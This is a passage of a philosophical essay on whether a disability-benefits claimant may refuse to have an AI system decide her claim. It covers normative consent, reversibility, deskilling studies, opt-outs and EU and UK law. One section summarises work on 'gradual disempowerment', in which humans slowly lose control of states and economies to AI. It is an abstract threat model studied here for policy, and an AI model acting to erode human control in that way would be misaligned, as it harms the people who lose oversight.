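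But automating disability claims is not much like slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man who sells himself as a slave gives up all future use of his freedom in a single act. The benefits agency can tell Mara to send her payslips or repay $900, but she keeps her job, her home and her vote. Permanence by itself doesn't make consent void, since people can validly consent to things they can never undo, such as giving a kidney to a brother.

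But a kidney donation is over once the surgeon has finished, whereas an authority goes on creating new duties. A closer comparison to Mara's case is a promise to let a cousin manage your money for life, with no way to remove him if he became incompetent. Although this promise covers only money, many people would doubt that it was valid, because you would have no remedy if he managed the money badly.

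The comparison with slavery is also stronger for some public functions than for others. If an AI system permanently decided who could vote and how to count the votes, people would lose their means of changing anything else the state does, so consent to that might well be void. Losing control of disability benefits would be serious, but voters could still use the rest of the state to help claimants, for example by paying them through a different agency.

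The agency has a good reply even if consent to permanent rule is void. Courts sometimes strike out an unlawful clause and enforce the rest of the contract. Similarly, Mara's imagined consent might be valid for the present and void only insofar as it binds her permanently. She would then have to obey the agency's orders today, but her duty could end if the system went badly wrong.

This seems right about Mara's duty, but the system could go on deciding claims after her duty ended, because striking out a clause doesn't bring back the caseworkers and nobody else could do the work. The void-consent argument therefore rules out a permanent duty, but the arrangement itself could still be permanent. The argument also doesn't settle whether the agency has authority over her on some other ground.

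The same argument doesn't defeat democracy, because citizens can together replace a government or repeal a law, even though no citizen can end the state's authority over her just by changing her mind. Rule is irrevocable in the relevant sense when even all the citizens together couldn't withdraw it. Whether one person should be able to leave by herself is a separate question.

### Room to change one's mind

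Estlund's "space to change" argument bears on lasting policies. The philosopher David Copp had compared Estlund's view with a weaker one, on which a political justification need only satisfy the reasonable views that citizens actually hold, now or in future. Estlund replied in 2011 that the weaker view ties people too closely to what they happen to think at a given moment. He accepts that contracts for cars and homes may hold us to what we agreed at the time. But he thinks a lasting policy isn't justified today if a citizen has reason to fear that they could reasonably come to reject it.

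Views about disability change. American psychiatrists added post-traumatic stress disorder to their diagnostic manual only in 1980. If a benefits agency had permanently fixed its list of recognised conditions in 1979, it would have kept turning away traumatised soldiers long after most people thought they deserved support.

As Estlund states it, the argument also covers policies that are easy to reverse. He considers the reply that a policy stops being justified once someone changes her mind, but he doesn't think this is enough. The reply seems better than he allows for a reversible policy, because parliament can repeal the policy once people have turned against it. If nobody can reverse the policy, people have to consider now what they might reasonably think later. So someone can accept the argument about irreversible delegation without accepting it about every law.

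The argument concerns legitimacy, so if it succeeds, it shows that the agency may not enforce its decisions. But it seems to affect Mara's duty to obey as well. In the same essay, Estlund writes that a political arrangement has authority and legitimacy only if people can justify it within public reason, meaning in terms that every qualified point of view can accept. *Democratic Authority* also requires this kind of justification for both authority and coercion. Any possible qualified objection defeats such a justification, so one that Mara might reasonably raise in 20 years would count now. However, his remarks about the church fathers of Prejuria can be read as tying a person's duty to doubts she actually has, in which case the argument would apply less easily to Mara's duty to obey.

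If consenting to an authority is like promising to obey it, the consent should still hold after we change our minds, which is another reason for caution. If Mara promised to accept the system for five years, she normally couldn't get out of it in the second year by saying she had changed her mind.

But before making a promise, it is reasonable to ask how likely you are to regret it and what you could do then. A buyer who regrets a 25-year mortgage, for example, can sell the house. If Mara expects people's views about disability to go on changing, she already has a reason to avoid a permanent arrangement, and that reason can help make her refusal permissible. It is a good reason if the system decides how much pain people should have to work through, but a poor one if the system only adds up their income, because people are unlikely to change their minds about how to do that.

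### What it is worth to be able to go back

Mara could also refuse because the agency would do more good by keeping its options open. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system will work as the agency promised and make 6,000 fewer mistakes a year than the caseworkers, which is a gain of 10 points if each point stands for 600 decisions. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw and will make 18,000 more mistakes a year than they do, a loss of 30 points. Everyone will know after one year whether the system has the flaw.

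The agency could adopt the system irrevocably, adopt it while keeping the ability to return to caseworkers, or wait a year and learn from another country that is trying it. The table shows what each choice is worth over ten years.

| | If the system works | If it has the flaw | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irrevocably | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Adopt reversibly | 100 | −30 | 74 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 90 | 0 | 72 |
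| Keep the caseworkers for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Irrevocable adoption has a positive expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If the agency can reverse the decision, it suffers the flaw for only one year, so the value rises to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74. If it waits, it misses the first year's gains but never suffers the flaw, so the value is 0.8 × 90 = 72.

Mara can therefore reasonably refuse irrevocable adoption even if she agrees that it would be better than keeping the caseworkers forever. The agency argued that she owes disabled people a fair share of help. But she would help them more by holding out for a reversible system, or even by waiting a year, so it is hard to see why her refusal would be wrong.

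This changes if the irrevocable system really is the only offer. Refusing would then give up 20 points, and she couldn't defend it by pointing to a better option. She might still object to a one-in-five chance of 180,000 extra mistakes, but she would be objecting to the size of the risk. The agency can't make its offer the only one by dismissing the caseworkers first. It would need a reason outside its control, such as most of them being about to retire and nobody being willing to replace them.

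The result also depends on how likely the flaw is. If the chance were below about 3%, adopting the system immediately and irrevocably would be better than waiting a year. If it were above 25%, waiting would be better than even reversible adoption. Stronger evidence that the system is reliable therefore weakens the case for waiting.

Two of the assumptions are optimistic about the agency's ability to go back. Suppliers replace their models, so a new flaw could appear in year seven, and being able to go back only in the first year wouldn't help. The table also assumes that the agency can go back immediately. If rebuilding the old service took two years and the flawed system kept running meanwhile, the agency would lose 90 points to the flaw instead of 30. Reversible adoption would then be worth 62, which is less than waiting.

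If every country waits for another to run the trial, nobody learns anything. The claimants in whichever country goes first take the risk for everyone else. Mara can hardly claim to be doing her fair share if she supports trials only abroad. She could reasonably ask for a smaller trial at home, with 10,000 claims instead of 100,000.

### Do people lose skills they stop using?

Whether the agency could go back depends partly on whether people can still do the work. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence of lost skills. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors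 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% of those from the three months after.

This would be a large loss in a short time, but the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI. The patients in the later months might have been different, for instance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

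A more recent Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after they stopped using it they weren't clearly better or worse than before.

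These results don't rule out a small loss of skill among the experienced doctors, though they probably rule out one as large as in Poland. They also don't show whether the doctors became worse at spotting polyps smaller than 5 mm. Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies.

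So we don't know how much skill people lose by working with AI for a few months. But all these doctors continued to perform colonoscopies, whereas the benefits agency plans to take the work away from its caseworkers. Suppose 500 caseworkers now decide 200 claims each a year. Redeciding 100 claims a week to check the system would give only 26 of them regular practice. If the system failed, those 26 couldn't decide 100,000 claims a year, even if they had lost no skill.

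The agency might have trouble hiring replacements too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the work. A student who hears that the agency is automating its decisions has little reason to train as a caseworker. The agency could therefore start to lose its ability to return to human caseworkers before it switches the system on.

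### Suppliers and routines

Even with enough trained people, the agency might find it too expensive to leave. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term "lock-in" for the way choices become hard to reverse once established. Lock-in often depends less on how good the technology is than on the money already spent on it, the routines built around it, and the need to fit in with what others use. For example, British railway companies with different track widths fought a "gauge war" until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846.

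The agency could get into a similar position. Hospitals and the tax office might rewrite their software to send records in the supplier's format, and managers might forget how to organise the work of 500 people. If the system costs $5 million a year and returning to caseworkers would cost $60 million, plus their wages, the supplier could double its price and the agency would probably pay.

Railways also show that lock-in needn't be permanent. Jedlička notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War and later replaced them with a single standard. The important questions for the agency are therefore how long going back would take and how much it would cost. If going back took ten years, a claimant who is 60 today might never benefit.

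### Gradual disempowerment

The loss would be much greater if the same thing happened across society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their economies, cultures and states through many small changes, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because people vote and partly because states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and officials can refuse to carry out a cruel order. They contrast this with states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits supplied most government revenue, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to do what voters wanted.

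They also explain why governments might keep using AI. It is cheaper than officials, it won't challenge its superiors if they can control it, and a state that refuses to use it may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people come to depend on the state more than it depends on them.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is much less convinced of the danger unless the AI systems have the wrong goals or a few people end up with most of the power. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, political leaders could ask them for honest warnings and would have every reason to act on them. Davidson also thinks refusing to hand over control to such systems could be "a grave mistake", because people are often selfish and incompetent. Because the process would be gradual,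 people could deal with problems as they appeared.

However, people may see a problem coming and still fail to cooperate to stop it. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author gives the example of several governments in an arms race. Each might have an excellent AI diplomat, but the diplomats might only find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The co-author isn't certain of this, and says the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter.

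Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind leave out resistance to automation. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and more recently Hollywood's writers went on strike for rules about AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to all automate in the same way. That variation makes a worldwide loss of control less likely and would let countries learn from each other's mistakes. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect.

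Mara's objection is weak if she claims that automating one agency would disempower humanity. It becomes stronger as the state automates more of its work, because fewer officials elsewhere could take over if something failed. Davidson's reply also gives her some support. If the plan is to deal with problems as they appear, people need to keep the means of dealing with them, and an agency that gets rid of its caseworkers gives up the most obvious one.

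### The harm done by waiting

The agency could answer that delay does permanent harm too. If the system works, each year without it means 6,000 more mistakes. Suppose two-thirds of these are wrongful rejections, as before, and that 1% of the people wrongly rejected die before an appeal succeeds. A year's delay then means that 40 people die without the support they were owed, and Parliament can't help them by adopting the system later.

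This is a serious objection to anyone who treats waiting as the safe choice. But people would also die without support under a flawed system. If it made 18,000 more mistakes a year, it would cause 12,000 more wrongful rejections and 120 more of these deaths. Compared with keeping the caseworkers for ten years, irrevocable adoption would prevent 80 such deaths on average, reversible adoption 296, and waiting a year 288.

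The deaths therefore don't change how the options rank. They are a good reason to start a reversible system now, since waiting would mean another eight deaths, but they aren't a reason to give up the ability to reverse the decision.

Delay could matter more if the caseworkers were slow as well as inaccurate. Suppose claimants now wait eight months for a decision that the system could make in a day. We would then have to subtract the harm done by these waits from the value of holding off for a year. Irrevocable adoption would be better only if this harm exceeded 52 points, more than the system would gain in five good years. That might be true if the agency had almost stopped functioning, but an ordinary backlog is unlikely to be so harmful, and the agency could reduce it by hiring temporary staff.

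Mara also has to apply this reasoning to herself. If the agency offers her a system it really can withdraw, and she asks for another year to be safe, she has to explain why the extra safety justifies the burden on the people who are waiting.

### What would make the change reversible?

The agency should keep most of its caseworkers until the first year's results are in. The system could start with a tenth of the claims while the caseworkers decide the rest. The agency would gain less in the first year if the system worked, but the system would do far less damage if it didn't, and the agency could return those claims to caseworkers within days.

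After that, it could keep a permanent group of 50 caseworkers who decided 10,000 claims a year. At the usual error rates, this would mean 600 extra mistakes a year, a loss of 1 point annually or 10 points over ten years. That loss is reasonable, since being able to go back was worth 54 points over the same period in the example. The loss could be smaller still if the caseworkers took many of the claims about rare conditions, where the system might do worse than they do. They would also need some ordinary claims to stay in practice.

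If each caseworker could train three new ones a year, the 50 would become 200 after one year and 800 after two, so the agency could rebuild its old workforce of 500 in less than two years. It would need a faster remedy in the meantime. Keeping the previous version of the software ready to run would let it undo a bad update in a day, but wouldn't help with a flaw that both versions shared.

The contract with the supplier should also let the agency own its records, store them in a format that other software can read, and leave without a large penalty. Parliament could also make the automation law expire after five years unless renewed, so that the system's opponents wouldn't have to win a vote to end it. But an expiry date would help only if the agency still had caseworkers. Without them, members of parliament would have to renew the law or leave claimants with nobody to decide their claims.

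Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value such safeguards give up, the more reason people have to get around them. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. After several good years, a finance minister might well ask why the agency is paying 50 people to do what software does better. The law should therefore set the minimum number of caseworkers, so that the agency can't quietly remove it to save money.

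The agency could also test whether it can go back by switching the system off in one district for a month each year and letting the caseworkers decide every claim there. If they kept up, and the agency published a realistic plan for doing the same everywhere else, Mara could no longer reasonably refuse on the ground that the change was permanent. If they fell behind, she would have good evidence that the change was becoming permanent.

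## Should dissenters be able to opt out?

If the benefits agency keeps 50 caseworkers in case the AI system fails, it could also have them decide the claims of people who object to the system. Mara could then opt out, and a caseworker would decide her claim while the system went on deciding most other people's. She would be refusing the system only for her own claim, whereas the public withdrawing it would end its use for everyone. The opt-out wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that no claim should go to a machine.

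If Mara opted out, she would be refusing only to have an AI decide her claim. She would still accept the agency's authority, and she would have to send a caseworker her payslips if asked. If a caseworker can decide her claim without making anyone else worse off, it is hard to say whom she wrongs. The agency argued that she owes disabled people a fair share of help, but her choice would not reduce the help they get. The only person it might harm is Mara herself, because a caseworker is more likely than the AI to decide her claim wrongly.

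### What opt-outs cost other people

Suppose again that the system gets 24% of the 10,000 rare-condition claims wrong and 4% of the others, while caseworkers get 12% of either kind wrong. The 50 caseworkers can decide 10,000 claims a year, so the agency gives them 6,000 rare-condition claims and 4,000 ordinary ones to keep them in practice. If nobody volunteers for a caseworker, the agency picks those 4,000 people at random, and their risk of a wrong decision rises from 4% to 12%.

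If Mara has an ordinary condition and opts out, she takes one of these 4,000 places, and somebody who didn't want a caseworker gets the more accurate system instead. Once the places are full, each further opt-out takes a caseworker away from someone with a rare condition, whose risk doubles. The table shows the effect on everyone else if all those who opt out have ordinary conditions and the agency hires nobody.

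| People who opt out | People with rare conditions who lose a caseworker | Change in other people's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 80 fewer |
| 4,000 | 0 | 320 fewer |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 40 more |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 400 more |

So the first 4,000 people to refuse the system benefit others. With 6,000 opt-outs, there would still be 80 fewer mistakes among everyone else, but 2,000 people with rare conditions would be worse off so that the people opting out could avoid a system that works well for them. Refusal would be much easier to call wrong in that case.

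The agency could prevent it by limiting opt-outs to 4,000 a year or by hiring more staff. If a caseworker costs $60,000 a year and decides 200 claims, each extra claim costs $300. Serving 7,000 dissenters would take 15 more caseworkers and cost $900,000 a year, money that could instead pay 90 people a $10,000 benefit. Mara would need a better reason for opting out than a mild preference for dealing with a person.

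Charging dissenters $300 each would protect everyone else, but few people applying for disability benefits could pay it. A separate queue would be fairer if it moved reasonably fast. If the AI system decided claims in a day and a caseworker took eight months, a claimant without savings would have no real choice.

Opt-outs may also attract people who know their claims are weak, since they have a reason to prefer whichever method makes more mistakes. The agency could have a second caseworker check some of these claims, which would add to the cost.

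Estlund measures a fair share by what would happen if everyone did the same. Even if the agency couldn't cope with everyone opting out, Mara can justify doing so under the rule "opt out if you strongly object and there is room", because nobody would be worse off if everyone followed it. Armies have excused conscientious objectors on similar terms, knowing that most conscripts wouldn't ask.

Nobody can opt out of some systems, such as one that directs a city's evacuation. For those systems, proposing an opt-out does not weaken the case for a duty to consent.

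### Organ donors who say no

Normative consent has come closest to public policy in organ donation. In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, Saunders (2010) used Estlund's idea to defend taking organs from people who die without registering an objection.

The usual defence of such a policy is that most of these people would have agreed. Manson, in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, reports that only 25% of people in the UK had registered as donors, although 90% of those in a 2005 survey favoured donation. But people may say they favour donation without being willing to register, and some of those who stay silent surely object. Saunders avoids guessing what people would have agreed to by arguing that most of them have a duty to donate, because donation can save lives with little or no burden to them. On his view, if it would be wrong for them to refuse, it doesn't matter that they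 never agreed.

Saunders thinks doctors must not take organs from people who opt out. Some of these people have good reasons, such as a religious objection, and aren't doing anything wrong. Others act wrongly, like someone who lets a child drown to keep her clothes dry, but he thinks doctors must still respect their refusal, just as they let patients turn down treatment for bad reasons.

Potts, Verheijde and colleagues, in *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation*, replied that this argument leads to "mandatory consent" and that the policy would be totalitarian. They thought Saunders couldn't say both that everyone has a duty to donate and that some people have good reasons to refuse. They also argued that donors may not be dead when surgeons remove their organs, in which case it is far from clear that anyone has a duty to agree.

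The point about good reasons seems mistaken, because Saunders claimed only that most people have the duty. Saunders (2011) replied in *Normative consent and organ donation* that the policy was not totalitarian, since people could opt out even without a good moral reason. This is a good answer as long as people know they can opt out and can do so easily.

Manson's criticism is more troubling. He thinks Saunders ends up with "a strong obligation to consent, unless we don't want to". In his view, the only coherent version is that doctors may use organs without consent unless someone objects, and then consent has almost no part in the theory.

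The joke isn't quite fair, because a person can have a right to do something wrong. If she opts out, she still has a duty to donate, but nobody may act as if she had fulfilled it. Manson's point about silence is stronger. Estlund argues that never having consented doesn't block an authority, because a refusal wouldn't have blocked it either. Saunders thinks a refusal would stop the surgeons, so he can't use Estlund's argument to explain why silence doesn't. He could say that a right to do wrong protects people only if they actively exercise it. That is plausible, but it is a new argument rather than an application of Estlund's.

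Applied to the benefits agency, Saunders's view would let the system decide by default and give a caseworker to anyone who asked. The parallel with organ donation is imperfect in two ways. First, taking an organ is something surgeons do to a body, so on Estlund's distinction it is an imposition rather than an exercise of authority. An explicit refusal might therefore have force against organ removal and still be null when Mara refuses an authority. Second, someone who opts out of donation only wants surgeons to leave her body alone, whereas Mara wants a caseworker's time. Saunders can therefore protect every opt-out, but the agency has to consider how many its caseworkers can handle.

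### When silence can be real consent

England, Scotland and Northern Ireland have since moved to opt-out donation (Williams, O'Donovan and Wilkinson, 2022, *Presumed Dissent?*). Saunders later defended such policies in a different way. In *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions* (2012), he argues that under the right conditions a person who doesn't object has actually consented by her silence.

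An opt-out could be more useful to the agency than normative consent. Under Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, a claimant's silence doesn't count as consent if the alternative is to go without benefits. But if the agency writes to her, explains the system, and offers her a caseworker who will decide about as quickly, her silence could meet his conditions. The agency would then have her actual consent and wouldn't need to argue that she had a duty to give it.

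But many people don't read official letters. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice, and informed consent*, responds to a similar worry about organ donation. Some critics of opt-out policies would rather make everyone answer yes or no. Saunders points out that if people know little about donation, a forced answer won't be informed either, and if a publicity campaign would solve this problem, it would also solve it for an opt-out policy. He suggests writing to each person.

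The agency could do better than this because it already deals with each claimant. It could put the question on the claim form and have staff explain it to people who can't read the form or whose illness makes it hard to follow. If 30% of claimants later turned out not to know a machine had decided their claims, the agency couldn't treat their silence as consent.

### Len, Jen and duties that differ

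When there are more dissenters than caseworkers, it matters why the dissenters object. Estlund's example of Len and Jen suggests that the same offer could bind some dissenters and not others.

Jen had said she would help in the garage some Saturday, so she might be wrong to refuse Len's orders tomorrow unless she has important plans. The cases with and without those plans differ only in what else Jen wants to do.

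Estlund calls this a person-specific form of normative consent. It asks what morality requires of someone given her actual aims, and so combines two other approaches. In his theory of justice, Rawls gives all his imaginary choosers the same motives, so they all reach the same answer. Doctors with a patient in a coma, by contrast, ask what that patient wanted, without asking whether she was right to want it.

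Suppose one claimant wants her money quickly and has no view about software. Another belongs to a religious community which teaches that only a person may judge another person's suffering. If each asks for the last available caseworker, it might be wrong for the first to insist but not for the second. Even if the agency is right that the system works well and that people urgently need it, normative consent might give it authority over only the first claimant.

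The more an opt-out harms other people, the stronger the objection has to be. If Len had to empty the garage before the buyers arrived on Sunday, Jen's plan to see a film would no longer be a good enough reason to opt out. Wanting to annoy Len wouldn't count even if the garage could wait for months.

Jen had also promised to help. Mara has made no such promise to the agency, so the duty to do a fair share for disabled people would have to take its place. That duty leaves her some choice about how to help, just as Jen can choose which Saturday to help. But if Mara also opposes every other way of reducing the agency's mistakes, she is like Jen if Jen were busy every weekend.

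An agency would find this idea difficult to apply directly. Officials would have to decide whose convictions were sincere, which would favor people who describe their beliefs well. They might also have to question sick people about their religion. The agency would do better to give a caseworker to anyone who asks until places run low, and only then give priority to people with serious reasons. It could accept a short written statement of those reasons and hold a lottery if too many people sent one.

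### What the law lets people refuse

The law in Europe and the UK gives people more help in challenging an automated decision than in avoiding one.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on health data require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

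Mara could refuse if a disability agency in the EU relied on her consent, but not if it relied on a suitable law. That law would have to protect her interests. The GDPR expressly lets people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision when an organisation relies on consent or a contract. If the organisation relies on a law instead, whether people have these rights depends on that law.

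An agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker approve the system's decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had turned someone down after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they don't invoke it. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but a benefits agency would still be taking a risk if it relied on a caseworker who almost always approved the system's recommendation to keep it outside Article 22.

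The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The existing Article 22 still applies, because negotiators aren't expected to agree on the remaining parts of the package until the first half of 2027, according to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

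The EU's AI Act gives people no right to refuse. Article 86, as quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets someone ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision relies on certain high-risk systems and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. An explanation could help Mara appeal, but the right to appeal has to come from another law. AlgoSoc argues that the right to an explanation may add little to the one people already have under the GDPR.

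Mara may also have to wait for it. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a law the European Union published in July postponed the main high-risk rules for such systems to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. People probably can't make much use of Article 86 until those rules apply. If an agency starts using a system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the agency may have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

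The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with rules that came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. Mara could therefore contest such a decision but generally could not opt out of automated decision-making.

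The British rules are stricter about health data. A disability agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis for the decision that also meets a test of substantial public interest. As in the EU, Mara could refuse if the agency relied on her consent, but parliament could remove that choice by authorising the decisions.

People who can't use a right to contest an AI decision benefit less from it than from a right to refuse AI delegation. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 4,000 disabled people a year and half of them appeal successfully. The other 2,000 get nothing from their right to human intervention, perhaps because they are too ill to appeal or don't realise the system made a mistake.

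### Letting AI approve claims but not reject them

Law professor Frank Pasquale discusses a use of AI that would avoid this problem. His *Normative Dimensions of Consensual Application of Black Box Artificial Intelligence* (2021) considers using black-box AI, whose reasoning people can't follow, on benefits claims with claimants' consent. He suggests that if a certain combination of medical records has always led to an award, officials might fast-track similar claims or simply pay them, but he calls using black-box AI to deny benefits "an untested and dangerous proposal".

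An agency could combine consent with this distinction by adding a checkbox to the claim form. If a claimant ticks it, the system either approves her claim at once or passes it to a caseworker. If she leaves it blank, a caseworker decides from the start. Ticking the box could get her the money sooner, and the system could never reject her claim.

Suppose everyone ticks the box and the system approves 40,000 of the 100,000 claims. The agency would then need 300 caseworkers instead of 500. But it would gain more speed than accuracy, because the claims the system classifies as obvious are probably ones caseworkers would have approved anyway. Most of the 8,000 wrongful rejections a year might remain.

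The system could also influence rejections indirectly. A caseworker who knows that the system has passed over a claim may assume the claim is weak. The agency shouldn't tell caseworkers which claims the system has passed over, and it could mix in some claims the system would have approved so that caseworkers can't guess.

Caseworkers would also need to compensate for what the system misses. Pasquale and Malgieri's *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* discusses a proposal to score claims by their words and the relationships between them. A high score would mean that a claim resembled earlier successful ones, although the software wouldn't understand any of them. A man who wrote "my legs have packed up" might score lower than someone who copied the right phrase from a doctor's letter, and would then wait longer for the same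 benefit.

Mara could still leave the box blank. If the system would have approved her claim, her refusal costs the agency about $300 of a caseworker's time. That seems too little to make refusing wrong, at least while few people do it. People who tick the box have actually consented, so the agency doesn't need to argue that they ought to have consented.
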